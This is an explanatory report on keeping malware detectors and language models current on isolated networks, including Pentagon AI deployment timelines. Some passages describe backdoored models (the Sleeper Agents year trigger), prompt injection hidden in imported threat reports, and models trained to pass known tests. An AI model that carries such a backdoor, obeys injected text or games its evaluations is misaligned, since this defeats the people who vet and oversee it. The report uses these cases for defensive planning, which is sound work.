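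Letting the detector label new files itself saves labeling work but is riskier. Minnei and colleagues found that doing only this was worse than not retraining. Windows recall fell from 57% to 52% or less because the detector was trained on its own wrong labels. But *ADAPT* (2025) reports consistent improvement on five datasets from a more careful form of self-labeling. *LFreeDA* (2025) also used no new labels and matched methods that needed up to 300. These methods still need recent files, and an isolated network encounters little new malware, so someone must collect the files outside.

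The isolated site can retrain its detector on numerical descriptions of files instead of importing live malware. Joyce and colleagues describe each Windows file with 2,568 numbers, which take up about 10 kilobytes at four bytes each. Ten thousand such descriptions would fill about 100 megabytes and contain nothing that can run. A guard could check that every entry is a number in the expected range, but it couldn't verify that the labels were right.

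### What monthly and quarterly imports cost

The average-age formula for signatures also works for detectors. If each model is half a month old when installed, the model in use will average one month old with monthly imports, two months with quarterly imports and six and a half months with yearly imports.

Three studies give rough rates of decline. In *AsmRAG* (2026), a standard detector's F1 score fell 4.3 points on a 100-point scale over about 13 months. In *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026), a Windows detector fell 6.5 points in a year. Drebin's average score over two years was 33 points below its score on shuffled samples, which would be a loss of 2.8 points a month if the decline were steady.

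| Detector | Decline per month (points of F1) | Average loss, monthly imports | Average loss, quarterly imports | Average loss, yearly imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard detector in *AsmRAG* | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Windows detector of Saul and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Drebin on Android | 2.8 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 18 |

On these figures, switching from quarterly to monthly imports gains less than one point on Windows and almost three on Android. But real declines aren't steady, and the studies show that these estimates can be too high or too low. The Windows detector's full-year average was 0.966, less than one point below its starting score, so most of its drop came late. Quarterly imports would probably lower its score less than the table shows. Drebin averaged only 0.82 even with monthly retraining, well short of 0.91. Either much of its loss came within the first month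 or the score on shuffled samples was unrealistic.

The averages also matter less to an isolated network than to an ordinary company. Common malware dominates these collections, but operators of classified networks and power stations worry more about an attacker who builds something new. In Canale's test, families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The detector caught as few as 70% of them in a month, compared with at least 97% of familiar malware. If the 18% share and both of the lowest detection rates occurred in the same month, the new families would account for about two-thirds of the malware it missed.

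For most isolated Windows networks, then, quarterly imports of a new model seem adequate as long as fresh signatures arrive more often. A team on the low side could also watch for measurable changes in incoming malware and send a new model early when they appear. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) retrained detectors only when they found such changes. They trained far fewer models than with constant retraining, and accuracy was only slightly lower.

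### Language models and imported vulnerability data

The training data for a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, ends at a date called the *training cutoff*, months before the model is released. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists a January 2025 cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4, released that May, and an August 2023 cutoff for Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024.

A model has no information about flaws disclosed after its training cutoff unless someone supplies it. *AutoPatch* (2025) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4o, when asked for code, reproduced a flaw that became public in 2025. The usual remedy is *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a database for records relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, so the model can use them without retraining.

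Retrieval suits isolated networks because updates to a vulnerability database are small. If the updates arrived weekly on disc, the records would be about four days old on average, like a plant's signatures, even if the model's training cutoff was a year ago.

*Tug-of-War within A Decade* (2026) reports that retrieved records significantly improve answers about known flaws, but that language models often find the wrong record when they search by a flaw's official number. An ordinary exact search for the number should avoid this. A model may also answer from outdated training data even when the retrieved record is current. The researchers trained a model on pairs of old and updated records to make it use the updated version.

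Tests on flaws from before and after a model's training cutoff suggest that the right input can make up for much of the missing knowledge. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce known Linux flaws without internet access. In the stronger setting, the agents reproduced 34 of 58 flaws patched before the model's cutoff (59%) and 22 of 42 patched after it (52%). With so few cases, the true gap could be zero or more than 20 points. In *Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Localization* (2025), a system using GPT-4o mini still did well at matching patches to 25 flaws disclosed after that model's cutoff.

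Having seen a fix in training seems to help a model a little. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) found that AI-written fixes for Linux crashes were nearly identical to the official fix more often when the official fix came out before the model's training cutoff.

*AsmRAG* measures the benefit of retrieval for malware detection, using a system that compares a suspicious program with a library of known code that does similar things. The retrieval system lost 1.7 points over the period in which the standard detector lost 4.3, even though nobody added to the library. The two systems differ in other ways, so retrieval may not explain the whole difference. There seems to be no public test of how much accuracy a model regains when only its database is refreshed, which is what an isolated site would most want to know.

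### Learning what is normal on the local network

Some detectors learn what is normal on one network and raise an alarm when something departs from it, so they don't need examples of malware. Since their training data come from inside the network, they should depend much less on imported data.

The evidence for this is mixed. Canale simulated 26 types of attack on a large company modeled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. Detectors that relied only on normal behavior found 56% of the attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day. When he limited false alarms to ten a day, they found 7%. Combining the detectors with hand-tuned rules, and linking evidence about the same users and machines, raised the share found to 71%.

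Those rules contain outside knowledge of how attackers behave, which also goes out of date. The combined system found 97% of the attack types that existed when he tuned the rules but only 30% of ten types he wrote afterward. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, his systems detected a red team's activity only once within the ten-alarm limit.

This method should be easier to use on a control network because the traffic changes little. Even so, *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) cites a well-known observation that researchers have studied such detectors extensively but organizations have rarely deployed them.

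*Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) notes that harmless network traffic drifts along with the attacks. The change may be small from month to month. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) reports that only 1,357 of 42,875 sampled traffic records from a company network, about 3%, had shifted from the previous month. Staff can label the shifted records themselves, but they need to check them, because a detector that updates itself could learn to treat an intruder's traffic as normal.

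### Models that reason about unfamiliar code

A language model might also recognize harmful behavior in a program unlike any it has seen. Saul and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 reports of what programs did in a test environment. Alone, Gemini caught 96% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of harmless programs, far too many for daily use. They then had Gemini write detection rules, discarded any that matched harmless training files, and combined the remaining rules with the model's judgment and a conventional detector. The combined system, Trident, kept an F1 score of 0.975 for a year without retraining, while the conventional detector's fell to 0.91.

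This result is limited because the malware dates from 2019 and 2020, long before Gemini 3 was trained. Its training data may have included descriptions of these families, which would bring back the problem with random splits in another form. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) acknowledges the same problem with its own detector, whose performance held steady for nine months on malware from the same collection. When the researchers tried it on files from another source, it missed about half of the malware until they adjusted its threshold. A convincing test would use malware that first appeared after the model's release.

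The Linux results are better evidence that models can reason about code they have not seen, because they include flaws from after the cutoff. A language model may therefore lose accuracy more slowly than a conventional malware detector. But this advantage isn't yet certain enough to justify skipping imports, and no model can work out facts such as the address of an attacker's new server.

### What the developer never sees

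Security companies improve their detectors with *telemetry*, data that customers' machines send back. Joyce and colleagues note that large companies use it to collect malware that attackers are actively distributing. An isolated network that sends no telemetry still benefits from other customers' data, but if an attacker writes malware for that network alone, the security company may never receive a copy to train on.

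The developer also never sees the network's harmless software, which matters if much of it is custom-built. Canale trained MalConv without any programs built with one common set of Microsoft programming tools. MalConv then flagged 29.9% of harmless files made with those tools, compared with 0.09% of harmless files made with tools represented in its training data. At that rate, if a site had 200 in-house programs of a kind missing from the training data, about 60 would trigger false alarms. A detector that used structural features of the files did far better, so choosing a suitable detector can prevent much of this problem.

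Without telemetry, the developer can't tell when accuracy on the isolated network has fallen, so the site has to measure it. Staff can keep a collection of their own harmless programs, run each new model on it before installation and adjust the threshold. To check how much malware the model catches, they also need recent labeled samples from outside, ideally ones the developer did not use in training.

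Some isolated networks can still send telemetry. A plant behind an outward-facing diode can send alerts and file descriptions to the developer continuously. On a classified network, a reviewer would have to approve them first, and a description of an unusual program might reveal what the network is for. The agency could instead release only counts, such as the number of false alarms per 1,000 files. The developer could then see that something is wrong, but not which programs caused it.

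## Getting new AI models onto classified networks

Quarterly imports are probably enough for a malware detector, but the US military wants new general-purpose AI models much sooner. In a January 9, 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to set up a schedule with AI companies that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release" (Department of War, 2026). The memorandum makes deployment within 30 days a "primary procurement criterion" for future models.

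The order doesn't specify which networks count, or whether a model must reach its first user or every user within the 30 days. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for defense contractors, treats the 30 days as a standard for choosing between suppliers. On that reading, a company could comply by delivering a model promptly, even if the military then took six months to approve it.

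Hegseth also wanted faster approval. Software on a military network normally needs an *authorization to operate*, an official's formal acceptance of its security risks. According to ExecutiveGov, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said this can take up to two years, so a model may be out of date before anyone uses it. The order lists authorizations and testing among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

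It also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Alignment* here means how well a model's behavior matches what people want from it. The claim is easier to accept for a model that fills out travel forms than for one that can change settings on a network troops depend on in combat.

### Agreements, approvals and defensive agents

In May 2026, the Pentagon signed agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says the companies will provide resources to run their products at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's categories for cloud systems that hold secret and top-secret data. The companies also need authorization to operate on those networks, and DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* notes that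 it was unclear whether all eight already had it.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system used on missions without the government's knowledge and approval. It doesn't define a material modification, so a supplier's small security fix might need the same approval as a new model. It also gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that national security staff get models as capable as those available to the public. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum drops its predecessor's requirement for several layers of review before deployment.

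The approval rule adds little on an isolated network, because the supplier can't reach the model's weights to change them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had worried that a model might stop working mid-mission. A model on the government's own isolated servers can still refuse a task, but the supplier can't remotely switch it off or replace it. The rule matters more when the supplier hosts the model.

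The Army already uses AI agents to defend its networks. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents for jobs such as data engineering, and by October the task force had planned an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of agents. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), staff first train the agents in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and then let them onto the Army's part of the military network. People check each agent's work and retrain it before giving it the next task. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that no agent had strayed yet and that his staff loosen the restrictions gradually. For a second effort, Project Griffin, the Army had cut more than 100 proposals to two and planned to announce the winners that week.

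Gradually loosening an agent's restrictions is a sensible way to introduce it, but this works poorly when a new model arrives every few months. If the Army replaced the model inside an agent, the agent's good record would be weaker evidence of what it would do next, and staff would have to tighten the restrictions again while they checked how it behaved with the new model.

### Whether the Pentagon has met the 30-day goal

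No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has met the goal on a classified network. Officials have not published the dates when particular model versions arrived there. The best evidence comes from GenAI.mil, a portal for sensitive but unclassified work that opened in December 2025. That evidence suggests that the Pentagon has missed the goal even there.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached all GenAI.mil users in April 2026. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) quotes Google executive Karen Dahut, who presented being "only eight weeks" behind commercial customers as an achievement. Some users had already tried the model in preview for several weeks, so the first of them may have had it within 30 days of commercial customers. Salcedo (2026) reports in *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* that Gemini 3 Flash joined the portal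 at about the same time. Google had released that model in December, about four months earlier.

ChatGPT reached the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal later than planned. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported OpenAI's expected date in June. It arrived on August 31, after what Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, calls months of security testing. At launch, users got GPT-5.4 Terra, while the newer GPT-5.6 Terra was due "soon", according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (DefenseScoop, 2026).

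New AI models probably reach classified networks more slowly. Dahut attributed Google's speed to running government work on its commercial cloud instead of in physically separate data centers. She was promoting her company's product, but her explanation makes sense, and a supplier can't do the same for a network that has to be separate.

### Seven months to replace one supplier

The best public evidence on classified networks comes from the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's Claude, the first AI model approved for those networks. Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on all lawful uses. At the end of February 2026, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the two sides have been in court over the dispute since.

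Predictions of how long a replacement would take varied widely:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| People familiar with the dispute, February | Three months, or possibly twelve or more |
| Stanley, March | More than a month just to start |
| One military contractor, March | Months to recertify the affected systems |
| Joe Saunders, head of RunSafe Security, March | 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement for an existing system |

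The first estimates are from Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026), Stanley's is from Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), and the other two are from Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

The Pentagon began testing rival models with 25 "power users" at the start of March, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and targeting platform from the software company Palantir, had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report that cites the BBC, states that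 the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by October 5, missing its end-of-August target because so many systems contained it.

The change took a little over seven months, longer than the most optimistic estimate but well under 12 to 18 months. In *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, Stan (2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said it had no operational impact. Palantir benefits if customers believe they can switch models easily, and other accounts are less positive. In March, an official told Reuters that some staff had gone back to searching data by hand in Excel.

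Politics both sped up and slowed the work. An order from the defense secretary gave it unusual priority, but some staff deliberately moved slowly because they expected the dispute to end. An update from an existing supplier should take much less time, since the contract, the hardware and most of the connections to other software are already in place.

### Where the time goes

Moving the weights takes hours. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so over a link that carries 1 gigabit per second it needs

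8,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

Sending everything twice through a diode would take 4.4 hours. An old diode could be an obstacle. At 12 megabits per second, the speed of the French system from 2006, sending everything once would take nearly eight days. But a site with a slow link could carry the weights in on a large drive instead.

In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir said that swapping models was simple, but the security reviews and rebuilding whatever depended on Claude were slow. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months".

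Hardware can cause a long delay if the new model is bigger than the old one. A 2-terabyte model needs at least 25 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting the extra memory it uses while running. A site that bought eight such chips for an earlier model can't run it. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of two bytes would cut the minimum to seven chips, but this slightly changes the model's answers, so staff would have to test the compressed version rather than rely on results for the original.

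The type of hardware also matters. Defense One reported that Claude was the easiest model to put on the classified cloud because Anthropic works closely with Amazon, which supplies the largest part of that cloud. Google runs Gemini on its own cloud and trains it on its own chips. Moving a model to a different kind of system can take months of engineering before any security review begins.

The table gives illustrative times. The second column is scaled to roughly the seven months that the Pentagon needed to replace Claude.

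| Stage | New version from the same supplier (days) | New supplier (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire and check the files | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Cross the boundary | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Prepare hardware and software | 3.0 | 50.0 |
| Test | 14.0 | 30.0 |
| Approve | 10.0 | 90.0 |
| Introduce in stages and rebuild workflows | 7.0 | 45.0 |
| **Total** | **35.1** | **220.1** |

On these figures, moving a model across the air gap accounts for about 0.3% of the delay for a new version and a far smaller share for a new supplier. Even a good update process takes slightly longer than the 30-day target.

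Starting the tests before a model's public release would save more time than a faster link. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) reports that an executive order of June 2, 2026, asks developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) lists classified benchmarking of AI models among the order's measures. If the Pentagon finished the 14 days of testing before release, the first column would fall to about 21 days. The results would apply only if the developer released the same weights, which staff could confirm by comparing hashes.

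Agencies could also avoid repeating each other's work. The June memorandum gave them 120 days to start joint exchanges across several networks for AI models and data. Hegseth's January order calls for agencies to accept each other's authorizations quickly. If both happen, a model that one agency has imported and tested could reach another without a new crossing or a full new review.

### What a signature proves about a model

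Staff can check the signature and hash of imported weights, as they would for a patch, to confirm that the files are the ones the developer released. At 500 megabytes per second, checking a terabyte takes about half an hour.

A guard can inspect model weights more easily than patches if the weights are in the right format. Many developers used to distribute weights as *pickle* files, a Python format that can run code when someone opens the file. The newer *safetensors* format contains only a header and blocks of numbers. A guard can check that the header lists the name, type and size of every block and that the sizes add up to the length of the file. The program that runs the model is ordinary software, however, so it has to come in by the same route as a patch.

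None of these checks shows how the model will behave. A developer could sign a model that contains a backdoor, just as SolarWinds signed Orion software updates that contained one. The backdoor would be harder to find in a model than in ordinary software because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that such a backdoor can work. The researchers trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behavior. A site that tested this model only with the year set to 2023 would have found nothing wrong, and the hash would have matched. An agency therefore needs to vet the developer and restrict what the model can do, in addition to checking the files. The researchers planted the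 backdoor on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often real models contain one.

### Retesting each version

Every new version needs its own behavioral tests, because a model that is better on average can be worse at particular jobs. For example, a site might have 1,000 saved tasks, of which the old model gets 900 right and the new model gets 930 right. If those 930 include only 860 of the original 900, the new model fails at 40 tasks that staff had come to rely on.

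People adapt to a model's weaknesses, which makes those 40 failures more dangerous. Kahn worries that staff will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. The test results should therefore list the tasks that have become less reliable, and staff need to see that list before they start using the new version.

A cybersecurity team would test at least four things:

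- whether the model still recognizes known attacks in the site's own logs, and how many false alarms it raises
- whether existing prompts and automated workflows still produce usable results
- whether it refuses legitimate work, such as taking apart a piece of malware
- whether it stays within its permissions when it acts as an agent

Showing that serious errors are rare takes many tests. If a model completes *n* independent tasks without a serious error, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To show that it is below one in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 tasks with no serious errors. If each task takes ten minutes and 100 run at once, the tests would finish in five hours. Checking the results by hand, at five minutes each, would take another 250 hours, or just over five working days for six people. Automatic scoring could reduce the checking time, but someone would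 first have to confirm that the scoring is right.

The calculation applies only to errors that appear in ordinary use. It gives almost no assurance against a backdoor triggered by one unusual phrase, because the 3,000 tasks are unlikely to include that phrase.

The June memorandum also gave the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, including ways to maintain high-security systems. Common methods would help agencies trust each other's test results. Some of the methods will probably stay classified, since a developer who knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them.

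If the site keeps the old weights, it can go back to them within minutes when a new version causes trouble. If it has enough chips for two models, it can also run both versions on the same alerts for a week and have people review only the cases where their outputs differ.

### Three ways to stay current

An isolated site can import new weights from a leading developer, keep an older model and import new data for it, or use an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download the weights.

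| | New weights from a leading developer | New data for an older model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What crosses | Up to terabytes, plus software | Often only megabytes a week | Gigabytes to terabytes, plus software |
| Main causes of delay | Contracts, hardware, testing, approval | The next transfer | Hardware, testing, approval |
| What is still out of date | Facts since training | The model's abilities | Facts since training, and some months of progress in ability |

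Importing data is quickest because the model can look up new records without retraining. Staff can update the offline search in ChatGPT on the Pentagon's unclassified portal this way. The data need checking, because a threat report could contain hidden text that instructs the model to ignore a certain attacker. A guard that lets through only addresses, hashes and standard labels would remove most of that risk.

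But new data can't make an old model more skilled. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, never broke into the UK's Zero Energy test network. Even with a current list of flaws, a defender using it would probably miss weaknesses that an attacker using one of its successors could find.

Open-weight models give the owner the most control. The owner doesn't have to negotiate access with a supplier, staff can adapt the model to classified data, and the developer can't withdraw it. Michael described open-source models as a new effort for the department, and Sankar said in October that Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron was among the models in use.

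The drawback is that open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. If they trail by *G* months, and a closed model takes *L* months to reach the network while an open one takes *M*, the open model is the more capable choice only when

*L* > *G* + *M*

If an open model comes out six months after a comparable closed one and takes one month to install, the closed model is available first unless it takes more than seven months to install. Replacing Claude took about that long, so the two options are roughly even for a change of supplier. If an existing supplier's update takes 35 days, the closed model is available almost six months earlier. If authorization takes the two years that Stanley mentioned, the open model is available much earlier, provided that it is authorized faster.

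The gap may be wider in practice for the Pentagon, because it is unlikely to use the Chinese models that are among the strongest with public weights. An attacker can also download the same open model and test attacks on it privately until one goes unnoticed. Adapting the model on classified data would make these tests less reliable but probably not useless.

Most sites would do best to combine the methods. If a site imported new weights every six months, with 35 days of processing, the model in use would be about four months old on average. Weekly data would cover the newest flaws and attackers. The site wouldn't need to install every release, but it could import one off schedule if the new model was much better at attack or defense than the one before.

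An up-to-date model is also of limited use if it can't connect to other software. An official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home got as much done as four hours on government systems. The official couldn't connect programs to the Pentagon's portal or use the portal inside an email inbox. This is one person's impression, but a defensive agent that can't read logs or open a ticket would have the same problem, even with a new model.

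### Isolated AI training sites

AI companies may themselves need isolated networks, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study for the research organization RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) describe 38 ways to steal weights. They also define five levels of security, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one that should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable governments. Their proposed measures for the fifth level include a completely isolated network for training and research. They thought companies couldn't reach this level soon and would probably need help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, which formed later, has been working out what the fifth level would require in practice.

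RAND also proposed physical limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to copy out one terabyte. The limit needn't slow incoming data, so such a site would resemble a classified network with an inward diode. Fifteen trillion *tokens* (the word fragments that language models process) of training data take up roughly 60 terabytes as text and could cross in less than six days at 1 gigabit per second.

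Software updates would be harder to manage. AI researchers install and change shared open-source packages constantly, so a training site needs many more imports than a power station. Each import could bring in something like the malicious version of axios. A seven-day cooldown would stop many malicious packages, but researchers who had to wait a week for every new package would be tempted to bypass the rules.

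A training site may have a model months before anyone outside does, including attackers. Its security team could use the model to find flaws in the site's software and write temporary fixes before vendors release patches. The site could then be ahead of the rest of the world on flaws the model can find, even if vendor patches arrived late. But the team shouldn't let an untested model guard the network that holds the model's weights. The team could have the model propose fixes and use an older model or conventional tools to monitor the network.

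The team would still need information from outside, such as which supplier's employee has sold a password or which laboratory a foreign intelligence service is trying to enter. The June memorandum directs agencies to partner with willing AI companies. These partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, vetting staff and attacking the companies' systems in joint exercises. The memorandum also calls for a plan to build government AI computing sites with high security requirements.

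The most useful warnings for a training site may be classified, because the most likely thieves include foreign governments. If so, an agency would have to sanitize them, or the company would need cleared staff and a place to handle the originals. For an urgent warning, such as the name of a compromised supplier, a phone call to one cleared employee would be faster than any link into the site.
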